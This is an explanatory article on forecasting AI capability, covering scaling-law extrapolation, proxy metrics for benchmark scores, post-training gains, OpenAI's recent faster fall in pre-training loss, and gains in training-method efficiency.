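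Later work still objects to simple power laws but has not settled on a replacement. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) calls the power law the most representative choice for extrapolation, but agrees with Caballero and colleagues that the simple versions cannot reproduce the inflection points in many real results. It also notes that most methods give a single best estimate, and proposes a Bayesian method instead. A range of plausible curves would be more useful to a forecaster than one curve when exponents as different as −0.24 and −0.40 fit about equally well.

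### From loss to task scores

Users care about the tasks a model can do, which its loss measures only indirectly. A common way to forecast a task score is to fit an S-curve of the score against the logarithm of training compute. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Lourie and others that only a minority of such scaling laws extrapolate reliably.

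Patel and colleagues ran their own test on OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released copies saved throughout its training. They fitted curves to its scores over the first 80,000 training steps and predicted its scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far. They compared three methods on ten fairly easy multiple-choice benchmarks. The first method fitted an S-curve to the logarithm of the number of steps, which stands in for compute, the second fitted an exponential to the model's loss on web text, and their own fitted a power law to what they call a proxy metric. The table gives the errors, in percentage points, at the final step.

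| Benchmark | S-curve in compute | Exponential in loss | Power law in proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 12.9 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| HellaSwag | 10.5 | 9.4 | 0.3 |
| ARC Challenge | 7.1 | 13.1 | 2.2 |
| PIQA | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| MMLU | 5.8 | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| ARC Easy | 3.6 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| BoolQ | 3.4 | 11.1 | 3.7 |
| SocialIQA | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Winogrande | 1.8 | 7.8 | 1.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.0 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
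| Average | 5.5 | 5.9 | 2.4 |

The S-curve missed by 10.5 points on HellaSwag but by only 1.8 on Winogrande, although both test common sense. The HellaSwag miss could not be predicted from the quality of the fit, since all three curves had an R² above 0.9 over the first 80,000 steps. The S-curve was more accurate than the exponential in loss on only four of the ten benchmarks, but its average error was slightly lower, so neither is a safe default.

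A proxy metric measures how well a model predicts an expert's written solution. At each token, Patel and colleagues recorded measures such as whether the expert's next token was among the model's top five guesses, then averaged them, giving more weight to some positions, such as rare words. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the key steps when shown them, so the proxy can rise before the benchmark score does. For each benchmark, they fitted curves for 80 proxies to the first half of the early data and kept the proxy whose curve best predicted the second half.

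Choosing by a small hindcast inside the known data is good practice, and it may account for some of the method's success. The comparison doesn't show that power laws forecast better than S-curves, because the methods differ in their inputs as well as in the curve's shape. It also covers only one training run of a single model. A real forecaster would have to predict the proxy or the loss at the final step, whereas the number of steps is known in advance. That extra error may be small, since the proxies followed smooth power laws in a separate test that predicted them at four times the compute.

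Loss is an even weaker guide when models come from different developers. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on web text and compared that ranking with the models' rankings on six hard tests of science, mathematics and programming. The average rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement. A weighted combination of proxies reached 0.81 on tests not used to choose the weights.

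Zhang and colleagues, whose S-curves described the best scores attainable at each level of compute, found a similar weakness in base models, which have had only pre-training. Base models trained with more compute often scored lower than smaller ones, while the best scores after further training rose much more consistently with compute. Base models were already close to the attainable score on tests of knowledge, but well below it on hard mathematics and following instructions. Forecasts of those two skills therefore depend heavily on what developers do after pre-training.

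### Gains that pre-training loss misses

Much of what developers do after pre-training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Pre-training loss does not measure the effects of this later training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3, which had about the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those are ECI points, the gap is more than a year and a half of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. Even a perfect scaling law for loss would have predicted almost no difference between the two models.

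A comparison of open-weight reasoning models suggests how large this omission is in general. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that, among models with the same base-model loss, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. This would mean that roughly half of the progress came from something other than lower loss. The result was similar whether loss was measured on code, web text or other data. Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to the leading closed models.

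Post-training can also follow a smooth curve. Patel and colleagues tracked proxies for the test performance of the reasoning version of OLMo-3-7B and fitted them with a − b·t^(−c), a power law in training steps that levels off at a. They extrapolated to nearly twice the compute, with an average error of 3.8% of each proxy's total range. The proxies also tracked the model's scores on the real tests, with an average rank correlation of 0.84. This is some evidence that improvement during post-training is smooth, but because the forecasts were only for the proxies and covered less than a doubling of compute, they provide little evidence of where a long run of reinforcement learning would level off.

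### The faster fall in loss since early 2026

Pre-training loss has recently been falling faster, not levelling off towards a floor. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed loss as a shared measure for AI developers. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same hidden sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

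The record follows two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and has risen by about 17% a year since. At the new rate, the loss falls by 0.12 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

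A scaling law with a fixed method implies the reverse. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss above the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year, so each year's fall is smaller than the last. In the invented example, fivefold growth in compute removes 21% of the loss above the floor each year. For compute alone to make the loss fall seven times as fast, the logarithm of compute would have to grow at least seven times as fast. A company that had been increasing compute fivefold a year would have to increase it 78,000-fold (5^7) a year. If its compute had been growing only 1.5-fold a year, a 17-fold annual increase would be about enough.

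The second case may be closer to what happened. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, similarly described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. gw does not claim to have proved this explanation, but considers it the default. If it is right, some of the recent speed comes from catching up, and the average over the whole record is a better guide to the long run. That average is about 0.045 a year, twice the old rate and less than a third of the new one.

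The results for individual models fit this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to improve with GPT-5.3. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model for its time, scored about the same as the much later GPT-5.5. OpenAI was therefore able to reach a lower loss earlier by building a bigger model, and the flat stretch partly reflects which models it chose to build.

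There are also doubts about the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits the hidden sample is small, though Mowshowitz thinks an artefact unlikely. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, the same predictive skill would give a loss per token about 5% higher. Left uncorrected, this would hide some early progress and make the old slope too shallow, but a change made in 2024 could not have caused a drop in 2026.

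Raschka mentions that developers adjust the share of code in the training data, among other things. A model trained on more code should predict code better, so part of the fall in loss may not extend to other text. Raschka would also have liked to see the losses plotted against training compute. Without that chart, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

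A sevenfold faster fall in loss does not mean sevenfold faster progress in ability. The best ECI scores began rising faster in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was barely moving, and stayed close to a straight line until at least August 2026, when OpenAI's loss was falling quickly. The two records need not match exactly, because the ECI record covers every company's models and the loss record covers only OpenAI's. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's loss curve in response, says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. Predicting particular abilities from that strength is harder. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

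### Better methods shift the curve

A small addition to the power law shows what a scaling experiment leaves out:

y = y_∞ + a·(A·C)^(−b)

Here A is the efficiency of the training method. If A doubles, a developer can reach the same loss with half the compute. A scaling experiment holds A at 1 so that only compute changes. However accurate the curve is, its forecast applies only if the method stays the same.

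*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three published estimates, which suggest that methods change quickly. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed at a fourfold gain a year, and Gundlach and others estimated a threefold gain.

Suppose the developer in the invented example has trained models with up to 1,000 units of compute and plans one with a million. If compute grows fivefold a year, reaching that scale takes 4.3 years. The scaling law predicts a loss of 2.13 for that run. If methods also become three times as efficient each year, A reaches about 110 by then, meaning the original method would need about 110 times as much compute to match the new one. The loss is then 2.06, half as far above the floor. The scaling law correctly described the old method but poorly forecast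 the best model 4.3 years later.

Unlike a scaling law, a trend fitted to release dates includes the average past improvement in methods. But it can't separate that improvement from growth in compute, and it fails when either one changes pace. A forecaster who extended OpenAI's 2022–2025 trend from February 2026 would have expected the loss to fall by less than 0.02 by November, but it fell by about 0.12. If the forecaster had known the planned compute, a scaling law could have shown how much of that fall to expect from a larger run, but the earlier losses didn't show how much unused research OpenAI was about to apply.

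Improvements in methods may also come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public training recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models by their scores on the ten benchmarks from the OLMo test, because loss on one fixed text isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different data. At 10^19 operations, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, training became 44 times as efficient in six years, which is a factor of about 1.9 a year.

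That is well below the published estimates of threefold or fourfold a year. Patel and Han used only public methods and a noisy measure, but the size of their models may also matter. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods that help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token, makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25.

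If A grew steadily between those two points, it would be proportional to compute to the power 0.11. Substituting this into the equation makes the exponent 11% steeper, raising it from 0.15 to about 0.167 in the invented example. The better method would then follow its own power law, close to the old one at small scale but further from it as runs get larger. A developer who compared the two methods only at 10^20 operations would see a 10% saving and might not adopt the new one. Tests at several sizes would reveal the steeper slope, which is one reason to run a new scaling experiment for each method instead of shifting the old curve by a fixed amount.
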